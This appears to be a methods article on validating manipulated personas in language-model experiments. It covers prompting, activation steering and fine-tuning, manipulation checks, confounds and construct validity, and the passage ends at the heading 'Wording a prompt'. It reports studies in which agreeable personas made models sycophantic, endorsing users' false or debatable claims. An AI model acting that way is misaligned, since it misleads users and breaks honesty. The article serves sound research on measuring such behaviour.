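# Validating manipulated model personas as instruments in AI behaviour experiments

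## Personas, traits and the logic of the experiment

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write in the voice of almost any character. Researchers use this ability in experiments. They make a model more agreeable, warmer or more cautious about risk, measure what else changes in its behaviour, and attribute those changes to the trait. The logic comes from psychology, where an experimenter might put half the participants in a bad mood and compare their decisions with those of the other half.

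In a simple experiment, a researcher instructs one copy of a model to be trusting, cooperative and keen to avoid conflict, and another copy to be blunt and argumentative. Users then put the same 100 false claims to both. Suppose the agreeable copy endorses 30 of them and the blunt copy 10. This result suggests but does not establish that agreeableness makes the model sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear.

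Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, ran a large experiment of this kind, using debatable opinions instead of false claims. They wrote 275 short character descriptions and had 13 small open models answer 4,950 messages as each character. Every message stated an opinion and invited agreement. Agreeing scored 1, partly agreeing 0.5 and disagreeing 0. Each model also filled in a 40-item agreeableness questionnaire about each character. In nine of the 13 models, characters with higher agreeableness scores agreed with users more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where the more agreeable half of the characters averaged 0.091 on the agreement scale and the other half 0.010. In the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, the correlation was negative, at −0.48.

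Anyone who attributes the positive results to agreeableness is inferring that the character description changed the trait and that the trait changed the behaviour. The description may instead have changed something else that affected the behaviour. For example, one of the disagreeable sample characters is a private equity partner who buys struggling manufacturers and strips their assets, while one of the agreeable ones is a monk under a vow of poverty. They differ in occupation, wealth and religion as well as agreeableness, and the test messages covered wealth, religion and politics. If the financier rejects a user's opinion about the rich, the reason may be a different view of wealth rather than low agreeableness.

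### Terms

A *persona* is the character a model speaks as, including its traits. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 studies that assign personas and found descriptions as different as "I am a woman. I have 2 kids", "Speak like Muhammad Ali" and a table row giving an age and an openness score. A model that isn't assigned a persona still has one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the idea that models learn to simulate many characters from their initial training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. So a "no persona" condition is an Assistant condition. The Assistant is not a perfectly steady baseline either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) linked it to a direction in the model's internal activity and found that some ordinary conversations push the model away from the Assistant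 persona.

A *trait* is a general disposition that should show across many situations. An agreeable character, for example, gives way in disagreements about restaurants as well as politics. The *target trait* is the one the experimenter wants to change, and the *induction* is the specific procedure meant to change it. Much of this research takes its traits from the *Big Five*, the most widely used model of human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Someone high in conscientiousness, for example, plans ahead and finishes things.

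Agreeableness is also a *construct*, an abstract property that researchers can't observe directly and can reach only through some operation or measure, such as a questionnaire. *Construct validity*, a term psychologists have used since the 1950s, is how well the operation or measure captures the intended construct rather than another. A prompt that adds exclamation marks to a model's answers without making it less stubborn has poor construct validity as an induction of agreeableness. A *manipulation check* measures whether the induction changed the target trait, for instance by counting how often a supposedly agreeable chatbot asks permission before acting. A *confound* is something other than the target trait that the induction also changes and that affects the outcome, such as the financier's views on wealth.

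An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, often scores these answers. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini grade how well each answer fitted an assigned occupation on a scale from 0 to 3.

### Three ways to change a model

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues sort the available inductions by where they act: on the model's input, on its internal activations or on its weights.

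Prompting changes the model's input. A *system prompt* is text that a developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, over 90% of which contained instructions about role or identity. A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from everything before it. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, write this as wₜ = f(c, w₁…wₜ₋₁), where f is the model, c is the context and the w's are the tokens so far. Prompting replaces c with p + c, where p describes the trait, and leaves f unchanged. The prediction then depends on all of p, including words that have little to do with the trait.

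*Activation steering* leaves the text alone and intervenes while the model is computing. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long: its activations, which form a vector h. To find a direction for agreeableness, researchers collect responses that show a lot of it and responses that show little, record the activations for both sets at a chosen layer, average each set and subtract:

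v = mean(h, trait high) − mean(h, trait low)

Then, as the model writes, they add a multiple of this *steering vector* to its activations, so that h becomes h + αv. Larger positive values of α push the model harder toward the trait, negative values push it toward the opposite pole, and zero leaves it unchanged. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of responses have in common but keeps every difference between them, so if the agreeable responses also happen to be longer, some of v will probably encode length.

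*Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that turn input into output. The researcher trains the model further on examples of the trait until it tends to write like them, and the change persists without a prompt. Retraining every weight takes a lot of computation. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) used a common shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), on two models of about eight billion parameters. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction ΔW = BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The training data in that study included social media posts labelled with Myers-Briggs types, a popular personality typology separate from the Big Five. People of different types presumably post about different things in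 different slang, and nothing in the training procedure makes the model learn only the personality and ignore these other differences.

### Who runs these experiments

Safety evaluators want to know whether changing a model's character weakens its good behaviour. Shah and colleagues address this question, as do Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who steered four open models toward various emotions and Big Five traits and then tested their safety, truthfulness and fairness. Some side effects were hard to predict. Joy lowered privacy awareness, while anger raised toxicity but made the models better at resisting leaks.

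Social scientists use personas as stand-ins for people. The prompt describes a respondent, and the model answers a survey or picks a product as that respondent would. Inducing a persona for this purpose is harder, because the simulated person has to resemble a real population and stay the same across conditions. Batzner and colleagues found that only 35% of the studies they reviewed discussed whether their personas were representative.

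A third group of experiments has people interact with the altered model and measures the effects on them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, steered Llama-3.1-70B to five settings, from cold and formal (a multiplier of −1) to warm and relationship-seeking (+1). They randomly assigned 3,534 people to these versions, some for a single conversation and some for one every weekday over four weeks. They had already checked the manipulation in a separate calibration study with 297 people, in which relationship-seeking behaviour rose in step with the multiplier. That study also tested for one obvious confound, a change in the coherence of the text, and found no significant trend.

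*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports a different precaution. Its two chatbots differed in whether they went along with users' mistaken beliefs, but were required to be indistinguishable when a user had none. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 1,258 people make advertisements with an AI agent whose prompt set each Big Five trait high or low at random. They claim only that their prompts induce "behavioral styles rather than latent psychological traits".

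### Two paths from induction to outcome

The intended explanation and its rival fit in one equation:

Y = bT + cC + e

Y is the outcome, such as the rate at which a model endorses false claims. T is the level of the target trait. C is anything else the induction might move, and e is random variation from answer to answer. The coefficients b and c are the effects of T and C on the outcome. In a diagram, one arrow would run from the induction to T and on to Y, and another from the induction to C and on to Y. Compare two conditions, average over enough answers for e to wash out, and the observed difference is

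ΔY = bΔT + cΔC

The experimenter wants to know bΔT but observes only the sum, ΔY. In the invented example with the false claims, ΔY is 0.20. Agreeableness could have contributed all of it, or only 0.05, with the other 0.15 coming from something else in the prompt. It could also have contributed 0.30 while something else reduced the total by 0.10. Because opposing effects can cancel out, a null result doesn't show that a trait has no effect. A manipulation check helps estimate ΔT but doesn't help estimate cΔC.

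What counts as a confound depends on the claim. If agreeable characters write longer answers because they are agreeable, and length affects the outcome, then length is part of how the trait works. If they write longer answers because the prompt happens to ask for detail, length is a confound. The measured answers could look identical in both cases.

The second term, the effect of being given any character at all, can be large. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 on Shah and colleagues' agreement scale with no character description and averaged 0.05 in character. That difference is nearly four times the gap between the agreeable and disagreeable halves of the characters. Greater agreeableness in the default Assistant doesn't look like enough to explain it, because the line they fitted for this model (agreement = −0.11 + 0.35 × agreeableness, on a scale from 0 to 1) predicts only 0.24 even for a maximally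 agreeable character. This doesn't invalidate the correlation across the characters, since all of them had a description, but comparing one agreeable persona with the unprompted model would be badly misleading.

An edit to a prompt can change a model's behaviour through its wording rather than through the variable it was meant to manipulate. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they instead paraphrased a sentence of each question, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases, and the two rates were not statistically distinguishable. They argue that every prompt edit is a compound treatment, because it changes the wording along with the intended variable. When they applied the same comparison to the task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies, a clear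 gender bias remained. With personality prompts, even a consistent effect can leave it unclear whether the trait or the wording caused it. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) found that models prompted to be low in agreeableness matched human judgements of search relevance better than the default did, but its discussion leaves it unclear whether particular words in the prompt had triggered more critical reasoning.

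With simulated people, C includes who the person is. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach is technical, the other general. To keep the conversation coherent, the model may turn him into a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the other. If he then reports being happier with the general coach, that coach may be better, or the model may have produced a man who is easier to please. In their notation, A is the treatment (the coach), L is what the prompt states about the person and X is the person's full set of attributes. The simulated experiment measures

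E[Y | A, L] = ∫ E[Y | A, X, L] · P(X | A, L) dX

In a randomised trial with real people, the last factor would be P(X | L), because the choice of coach can't change who was enrolled. In the simulation, this factor can also depend on A, and that dependence is the ΔC in the simpler equation.

An obvious remedy is to hold the other attributes fixed by stating them in the prompt. However, *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) points out that if a prompt mentions competitors' prices so that the model won't guess them from the product's own price, the simulated customer may weigh those prices more heavily than a real one would.

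A persona instruction may also fail. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told five open models that a simulated investor had no colour preference and was either risk-seeking or risk-averse. The investor then chose between two funds whose brochures had randomly assigned colours. When the volatile fund had the vivid colour, the risk-seeking persona chose it 95.0 percentage points more often than the risk-averse persona did, averaged over the models. The difference fell to 69.5 points when the colours were swapped. Two of the models with large gaps between the colour arrangements still reported, at least 97% of the time, that the investor had no colour preference, so a check based on the models' reports would have passed them.

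The two terms can almost be separated here. If colour adds to the effect of risk in one arrangement and subtracts the same amount in the other, then bΔT is the average, about 82 points, and cΔC is about 13 points in either direction. But Ren and colleagues also ran the choice without colours, and on four of the five models the averaged effect was more than 10% smaller than the effect in that version. So the terms don't simply add. The equation is useful for tracking what might have changed, but less reliable for subtracting a confound afterwards.

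## What psychology asks of an experimental manipulation

In 1953, in one of the first articles about laboratory experiments, the social psychologist Leon Festinger warned that it is "rarely safe to assume" that a manipulation will succeed and will "tie in directly with the concept the experimenter has in mind". *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) quotes this warning in a critical review of how psychologists have checked their manipulations since. A manipulation can fail in either respect. A film meant to make people sad may bore them instead, or it may make them sad and also hostile toward the experimenter for showing it. Asking viewers how sad they feel would reveal that the film had bored them rather than saddened them, but it would not reveal the hostility.

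### Networks and tables

To show that a film produced sadness and not hostility, a researcher needs measures of both and a reason to trust them. A new thermometer can be compared with an old one, but agreeableness has no standard instrument. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed judging a measure by whether its scores behave as a theory of the construct predicts. These predictions connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called the set of predictions a *nomological network*, which Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates as "lawful network".

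A network for agreeableness might include the predictions that agreeable people give way more often in negotiations, have fewer quarrels with neighbours and seem kinder to their colleagues, but don't have larger vocabularies. A questionnaire gains support each time its scores fit one of these predictions, and it gains more when the predictions concern different kinds of behaviour. Checking whether people who tick "I avoid conflict" also tick "I dislike arguments" is a weak test. When a prediction fails, either the questionnaire or the theory may be at fault, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

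Psychologists cite this advice more than they follow it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers use such networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed an easier procedure. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. The invented example below uses two Big Five traits, each measured by self-ratings and friends' ratings.

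| | Agreeableness (self) | Conscientiousness (self) | Agreeableness (friends) | Conscientiousness (friends) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (self) | (0.85) | | | |
| Conscientiousness (self) | 0.30 | (0.84) | | |
| Agreeableness (friends) | **0.52** | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Conscientiousness (friends) | 0.12 | **0.49** | 0.34 | (0.82) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, or how consistent each measure is with itself. They should be the highest in the table, as Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains. The bold numbers show that two methods give similar results for the same trait, which is *convergent evidence*. The remaining numbers are correlations between different traits, and they provide *discriminant evidence* when they are low. Here the bold numbers are well above the correlations between different traits.

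The table also shows how much a shared method raises the correlation between traits. Friends' ratings of the two traits correlate at 0.34, while the correlations between the traits across methods are only 0.10 and 0.12. Perhaps people who like a friend rate that friend well on everything. If the two self-ratings correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.30, the questionnaire would barely distinguish the traits, and a high agreeableness score might mostly reflect a wish to look good. Researchers could not detect this problem from the convergent correlation of 0.52.

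Researchers can check an experimental manipulation with a similar table that records changes instead of correlations. A prompt for agreeableness should raise agreeableness both on a questionnaire and in behaviour, and leave conscientiousness roughly unchanged on both. The network predicts some movement in closely related traits. But if conscientiousness rises as much as agreeableness, the researcher is not justified in calling the prompt an agreeableness induction.

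### What experimenters actually do

Chester and Lasko (2021), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, examined 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Experimenters had created the vast majority for the study at hand, without validating them beforehand. Only a minority had a pilot test or a manipulation check, and most of the checks were a single self-report question. Roughly two fifths relied on *face validity* alone, meaning that they looked as if they should work. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science* adds that only 9% had both a pilot test or check and a citation for the validation.

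The manipulations may still be valid. Chester told VCU News, in *An untested foundation?*, that "their validity is just unknown".

Hauser and colleagues reviewed 614 empirical papers published in five psychology journals from January 2015 to February 2016 and found that 204 (33%) included at least one manipulation check. The share among experiments is presumably higher, because some of the 614 papers reported no manipulation. In 180 of the 204 papers (88%), the researchers used a verbal measure and always placed it at the same point in the procedure, so they couldn't tell whether asking the question had changed anything.

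Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, looked for a more demanding check. What they call a *diagnostic* check tests whether the manipulation changed its target and also tries to rule out effects on rival variables. They coded 175 studies, 143 of them experiments, from a year of the attitudes and social cognition section of the journal that Chester and Lasko audited. About 40% of the studies had some kind of check, but only 5% tried to make it diagnostic.

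### Recalling a lack of control

In *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024) examined what one popular manipulation does. To make people feel that they lack control, experimenters ask them to describe an incident in which they had none, while a comparison group describes one in which they were in control. Researchers using versions of this procedure had reported that people who lack control are more inclined to believe in conspiracies or in a controlling God. Later attempts to reproduce such effects often failed, as in seven experiments by van Elk and Lodder.

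Bukowski and colleagues had two judges code 627 students' written accounts, taken from four earlier studies, for 13 features, such as whether the story ended happily, how long the situation lasted and whether it involved other people. They also analysed, in a similar way, 454 accounts from a version that asks only for positive events. In both datasets, the high-control and low-control memories differed not only in control but also in how emotional the event was and what kind of control it involved, among other things. The researchers then ran an experiment with 506 people and three versions of the procedure. The conditions differed in people's general sense of control, but also in emotionality.

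The induction therefore changed at least one thing besides its target, the sense of control. An experimenter who measured only the sense of control could have recorded a successful check and attributed any later superstition to a lack of control, even though unpleasant emotion could have explained it equally well. Bukowski and colleagues don't show that this confound caused the failed replications, but their result means that the original label on the manipulation was a guess.

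They also notice that many of the checks in this kind of research measure how participants judge a remembered event rather than how they feel now. Asked "How much control did you have in that situation?", someone can truthfully answer "none" about a flight that was cancelled last year and feel entirely in control today. The equivalent with a language model is to ask which character the prompt describes. A correct answer shows only that the model can read the prompt.

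### What a passed check establishes

The two-path equation makes the limits of a check precise. Suppose that the check is a questionnaire score, M. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, write it as

M = T + eₘ

where T is the target trait, as before, and eₘ is random measurement error. Over enough answers the error averages out, so a difference in M between two conditions means a difference in T. A passed check establishes that ΔT ≠ 0. The outcome, however, still follows

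ΔY = bΔT + cΔC

For the invented agreeable and blunt chatbots, ΔY was 0.20. Suppose that a check now finds them 2 points apart on a five-point agreeableness scale. Then 0.20 = 2b + cΔC, and many pairs of values satisfy this:

| Effect per point of agreeableness (b) | Due to agreeableness (bΔT) | Due to something else (cΔC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
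| 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The chatbots pass the check equally well in every row. In the third row, agreeableness did change but had no effect on the outcome. A more precise check or a smaller p-value would not help to choose between the rows, because nobody has measured C.

Even the claim that ΔT ≠ 0 depends on the questionnaire measuring only the trait. If the score also picks up the confound, so that M = T + kC + eₘ, the observed difference is ΔT + kΔC, and the chatbots can pass with no change in agreeableness. For example, the monk and the private equity partner in Shah and colleagues' experiment would answer an item about sharing one's possessions differently, but partly because they have different beliefs about money.

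Researchers sometimes estimate the effect of the trait itself by dividing the change in the outcome by the change in the check, a form of *instrumental-variables analysis*. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* recommends this as a complement to the usual comparison of conditions, which tends to underestimate or overestimate the effect of the target state. The paper applies it to a multi-site replication on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control wears it out. Critics had blamed the replication's null result on a partly ineffective manipulation, but the reanalysis also gave a null result.

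The division also shows what a confound does:

ΔY/ΔT = b + cΔC/ΔT

The estimate equals b only if cΔC is zero, so the method assumes that the confound has no effect. The error, cΔC/ΔT, also grows as ΔT shrinks. If a confound adds 0.05 to the outcome and the trait moves by 2 points, the estimated effect per point is wrong by 0.025. If the trait moves by half a point, the estimate is wrong by 0.10. A barely passed manipulation check should therefore make a reader worry more about confounds, as well as about sample size.

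Another approach is to treat the check as a *mediator*, a step on the way from the manipulation to the outcome. Lench, Taylor and Bench proposed in 2014 that researchers test whether the manipulation predicts the check and the check predicts the outcome. Hauser and colleagues object that the second link is only a correlation, even in a randomised experiment, so any unmeasured variable correlated with the check could explain it.

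Han and Lee found a further problem by simulating 1,000 experiments of 100 participants for each of 72 combinations of manipulation strength, measurement error and effect size. When the manipulation was strong and the check accurate, the estimates became unstable because the condition and the check score were almost the same variable, and the regression couldn't separate their effects. This seems especially likely with models. If an agreeable prompt puts nearly every answer at the top of the scale and a blunt prompt puts nearly every answer at the bottom, little variation remains within each condition for a mediation analysis to use.

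### Are checks worth having?

Sigall and Mills argued in 1998 that experiments do not need manipulation checks. *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, 2017) restates their argument. If a result has no plausible rival explanation, a passed check adds nothing and a failed one doesn't overturn the result. If there is a plausible rival, a passed check can't rule it out, and a failed check doesn't prove it, because the check may be a poor measure. Sigall and Mills made one exception for experiments where the outcome doesn't change, because a passed check then suggests that the manipulation worked and the hypothesis was wrong. Fayant and colleagues doubt even this, since the check may have responded to something that merely accompanies the manipulated trait.

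They also worry that checks make researchers overconfident. They surveyed 101 people at a 2016 social psychology meeting in Geneva and gave them the abstract of an experiment on whether likeable speakers are more persuasive. Half of the abstracts mentioned a successful check. Among people whose abstract had no check, 71% said that adding one would allow the conclusion that likeability caused the persuasion, but only 40% of those whose abstract had a check said that it allowed this conclusion. About 78% of the whole sample called a check necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment. Confidence in the result was slightly higher when the abstract had a check (5.1 against 4.5 on a ten-point scale), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So the survey is good evidence that researchers value checks, but weak evidence that checks make them overconfident.

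*Making inferential leaps* (Gruijters, 2022) goes further. It calls manipulation checks "at best uninformative" and suggests that they may lead researchers to test their hypotheses less severely. It recommends instead testing how specific a manipulation is, making predictions that could easily fail, trying to cast doubt on alternative explanations, and comparing how well the competing explanations do.

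Fiedler and colleagues take the opposite view of manipulation checks but share much of the reasoning. They consider a check a logical precondition, because an experiment can't test the hypothesis "if x changes, y changes" unless x changed. They also insist that no manipulation can be expected to affect only one variable. For example, some research finds that thoughts of death make people more politically conservative. They suggest the cause might be a broader sense of incompleteness, because interrupting people mid-task may have a similar effect.

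For Fiedler and colleagues, what matters is how much more probable the data are under the favoured explanation than under its rival. In odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(data | favoured explanation) / P(data | rival)

In the example of the monk and the financier, a higher agreeableness score for the monk is about equally probable whether agreeableness or views on wealth explain the difference in sycophancy, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the score hardly changes the odds. The researcher could instead write new characters and measure their views on wealth. If finding no difference between the agreeable and disagreeable groups has a probability of 0.9 under the agreeableness explanation and 0.15 under the wealth explanation, that finding shifts the odds by a factor of six in favour of agreeableness. These probabilities are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their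 exact values.

The two camps are partly arguing about different things. Gruijters, like Fayant and colleagues, criticises checks that measure only the target. Fiedler and colleagues defend checks that also measure rival variables the manipulation might have changed, and they would probably accept most of that criticism. They concede that nobody can rule out every side effect, so researchers should concentrate on the rivals that theory makes plausible. They also concede that a validated manipulation doesn't need a new check in every experiment.

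They do disagree about null results, and here Fiedler and colleagues have the better case. If an agreeable persona turns out to be no more sycophantic than a blunt one, we need to know whether the prompt made the model any more agreeable. A check on the target is imperfect evidence of this, but without one there is none. This justifies running the check, but not treating a pass as support for the causal claim.

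### Checks that change the result

Hauser and colleagues also object that a manipulation check can act as an intervention. A participant who fills in a compassion scale just after watching someone suffer is in a different state from one who only watched. The scale may shift attention to the participant's own feelings or reveal the hypothesis.

A manipulation check can change the result of an experiment, and there are examples of this in both directions. In one experiment, making people feel sorrow lowered their satisfaction with life in general, but the effect vanished if they first answered questions about their feelings. The experimenters thought the questions had led people to connect the sorrow with its actual source. In a set of studies on how easily things come to mind, the expected effect appeared only when participants rated the difficulty of the recall task before the outcome measure,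 so the check may have helped to create the result it was supposed to validate.

In a famous 1988 study, people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile. A large replication failed, but its organisers had added a video camera to verify that people held the pen correctly. In a later experiment, the effect appeared without the camera but not with it. Hauser and colleagues note that the difference between the two versions wasn't conventionally significant, so the camera may explain the failed replication, but this hasn't been established.

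Moving the check to the end keeps it from affecting the outcome but may make the check less accurate. Punishing an offender, for example, may relieve participants' anger or lead those who weren't angry to infer that they were. Researchers can instead use measures that participants don't notice, such as how often they write "we" rather than "I". They can also run the experiment with and without the check and compare the results, which Hauser and colleagues call the only way to find out whether the check interfered. Hauser and colleagues prefer to pilot the manipulation on a separate group of similar people. Fiedler and colleagues likewise suggest adding conditions solely to test the manipulation, and Fayant and colleagues say a check can be informative in pilot testing.

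### What carries over to models

Piloting works better with language models than with people. A human pilot group consists of different people from those in the main experiment, but a researcher can give the manipulation check to one copy of a model and only the outcome measure to another, with the same weights, steering settings and text. If the outcome is measured late in a conversation, the researcher should copy the whole conversation up to that point. A questionnaire in a fresh chat measures the persona only at the start, before the conversation can change it.

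Asking the questions in the same conversation brings back the problem seen with human participants, because the model's questionnaire answers become part of the input to the outcome measure. If the model has just written that it strongly agrees with "I avoid arguments", its input now contains two descriptions of an agreeable character, the prompt and its own answer.

Psychologists rarely run an experiment both with and without its manipulation check, but this comparison is easy to run with chatbots. Suppose that including the check in the conversation raises the agreeable chatbot's endorsement rate from 30% to 40% and leaves the blunt one's at 10%. The check has then increased the apparent effect of the persona from 20 to 30 percentage points. A researcher who ran only the version with the check would attribute all 30 points to agreeableness.

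When pilots are quick and easy to run, researchers can also cheat easily, perhaps without meaning to. *What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research* (Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues) warns against "manipulation hacking", in which researchers adjust a manipulation until it produces a large effect and don't report the versions that failed. A social psychologist might try five versions of a film, while a researcher using a model can try 500 prompts in an afternoon. Choosing the prompt that scores best on the manipulation check is less harmful than choosing the one with the best outcome, but it favours prompts that happen to echo the questionnaire. Researchers should at least report how many prompts they tried, and settle on the final one before measuring the outcome.

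Pilot results also go out of date. Hauser and colleagues recommend testing a manipulation shortly before the main study, on people like its participants, because the meaning of words and materials changes over time. Similarly, a new version of a model may respond differently to a prompt that worked on the old one, so researchers need to run a new pilot when the model changes.

Cronbach and Meehl's network is harder to apply to model personas. Psychologists have decades of data on what goes with agreeableness in people, but the same relations may not hold among the characters a model plays. In the largest of Shah and colleagues' models, for example, agreeableness went with less sycophancy instead of more. The induction or the questionnaire may have worked badly in that model, or agreeable characters may behave differently there. Psychologists face the same ambiguity when a test for people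 fails a prediction, but they have much more accumulated evidence for resolving it.

Finally, running a model thousands of times can make an estimate much more precise, but it does not improve validity. With the original 100 false claims, the 95% confidence interval around the difference of 0.20 runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.31. With 10,000 different claims, it would narrow to about 0.19 to 0.21. If most of that difference came from something else in the prompt, the researcher would have a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Repeating the same 100 claims 100 times would improve precision less, because it averages out the randomness of the answers but not the peculiarities of those claims.

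The extra runs are better used on different versions of the induction. Following an old rule in psychology, Fayant and colleagues recommend manipulating a construct in several ways, so that each version has different irrelevant features. If 20 agreeable characters differ in occupation, religion and income, many of the incidental effects should roughly cancel out, but they won't if all 20 are monks.

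## Choosing a way to induce the trait

To make a model agreeable, a researcher can prompt it, steer its activations or fine-tune its weights. Each method has different side effects, so the choice largely determines which confounds the experiment will have. The researcher then has to write the prompt, build the steering vector or assemble the training data, and decide how strong to make the effect.

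### What comes with each induction

A prompt usually names the trait, so a model told "you are very agreeable" can simply say that it is agreeable, and a judge looking for agreeableness may give it credit. In Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' study of occupational roles, Llama 3.1 8B named its role in roughly a quarter of its answers under a role prompt, which inflated prompting's apparent advantage over steering in some comparisons. Users can also override a prompt with their own instructions. Kirk and colleagues preferred steering for their trials partly because participants' instructions are less likely to override a vector. However, prompts require few resources, work on models whose weights are not public, and usually leave the writing fluent. Readers of the study can also inspect their full text.

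A steering vector lets the researcher increase the strength of the manipulation in small steps. But it can encode the style of the examples used to build it as well as the trait, and a strong vector makes the model's output less fluent.

A fine-tuned model needs no intervention while it runs, but it picks up the format of its training data as well as the topics and slang. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues fine-tuned models toward extraversion or introversion, the models differed greatly on a multiple-choice questionnaire but less in open-ended situations. The personality training data consisted of statements that fit or don't fit a trait, much like questionnaire items, so the models may partly have learned how to fill in questionnaires.

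In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the three induction methods on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They prompted it with examples of all five traits, fine-tuned it with LoRA on high-trait examples, and steered it with mean-difference vectors. In the table, the first number is the rise in how often the model's answers showed the target trait, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number in brackets is the percentage-point change in its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

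| Target trait | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.91 (−6) | +0.78 (0) | +0.64 (−14) |
| Agreeableness | +0.50 (−7) | +0.97 (−13) | +0.44 (−45) |
| Neuroticism | +0.97 (−8) | +0.95 (−15) | +0.50 (−25) |
| Openness | +0.24 (−7) | +0.21 (−9) | +0.10 (−3) |
| Conscientiousness | +0.81 (−7) | +0.78 (+1) | +0.29 (−43) |

Steering moved every trait less than prompting did and reduced accuracy more for every trait except openness. The agreeableness vector lowered MMLU accuracy by 45 points. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the steered model fell below that unless it had scored at least 70% before steering. The vector had therefore probably stopped the model from giving usable answers. If sycophancy were then measured in that model, the results would reflect this damage as well as the model's agreeableness.

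In Handa and colleagues' study, fine-tuning was the only method that induced much agreeableness. However, the classifier they used to validate the traits came from the same earlier project as the training data, so it may have scored the fine-tuned model higher for writing like those data. They also report steering only for Gemma, which has two billion parameters, and steering may disrupt a model that small unusually easily.

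Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried more than 15,000 configurations on four larger or newer models. Their best prompts for inducing emotions in Llama 3.1 8B combined an instruction with examples. GPT-4o recognised the target emotion in 87% of the resulting open-ended answers and rated their fluency at 4.6 out of 5. Recognition was 75% with steering at two middle layers (fluency 4.3) and 74% with fine-tuning (fluency 4.8). Strong steering at every layer raised recognition to 92%, but fluency fell to 2.4.

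Prompting usually did best for personality too. Steering was weak on agreeableness because adding a direction for warmth and positive feeling changed the model's tone but did not consistently produce the prosocial commitments that the questionnaire counts as agreeable. For example, the model might sound kinder while still refusing a request for help. Other vectors do change decisions. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), an altruism vector raised the average amount a model gave away in a money-sharing game from $15 to as much as $55.

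The ranking also depends on what the researcher wants to induce. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared prompts and vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 scoring each answer from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering averaged 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering averaged 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest this is because a vector can strengthen a disposition but is poor at supplying knowledge, such as the details of a physicist's life. The steered answers were also less relevant (44.0 on average, against about 80 for prompting) and less coherent (49.3, against about 88). These averages cover all trials, presumably including some at steering strengths that a careful experimenter would not use.

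Careful tuning can reverse the result. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), two of whom had worked on Banayeeanzade and colleagues' study, argue that earlier studies tried too few strengths, in units that aren't comparable across layers. They searched every layer and kept raising the strength until the text was no longer fluent. With the best settings, vectors beat an established prompting method in open-ended answers from 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%, and a prompt combined with a vector beat either alone in 13 of 14. The search may favour the vectors, because it picked the best of many layers and strengths while the prompts had nothing comparable to tune. The answers were also at most 64 tokens long and all began with "I would", so they are weak evidence about long conversations.

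I think these results favour a prompt for a first experiment, and a vector when the experiment needs graded levels of the trait or when users might argue with the prompt. Fine-tuning makes sense when the question is about fine-tuned models. Because side effects on safety can also differ between methods, important results are worth repeating with a second method.

### Wording a prompt

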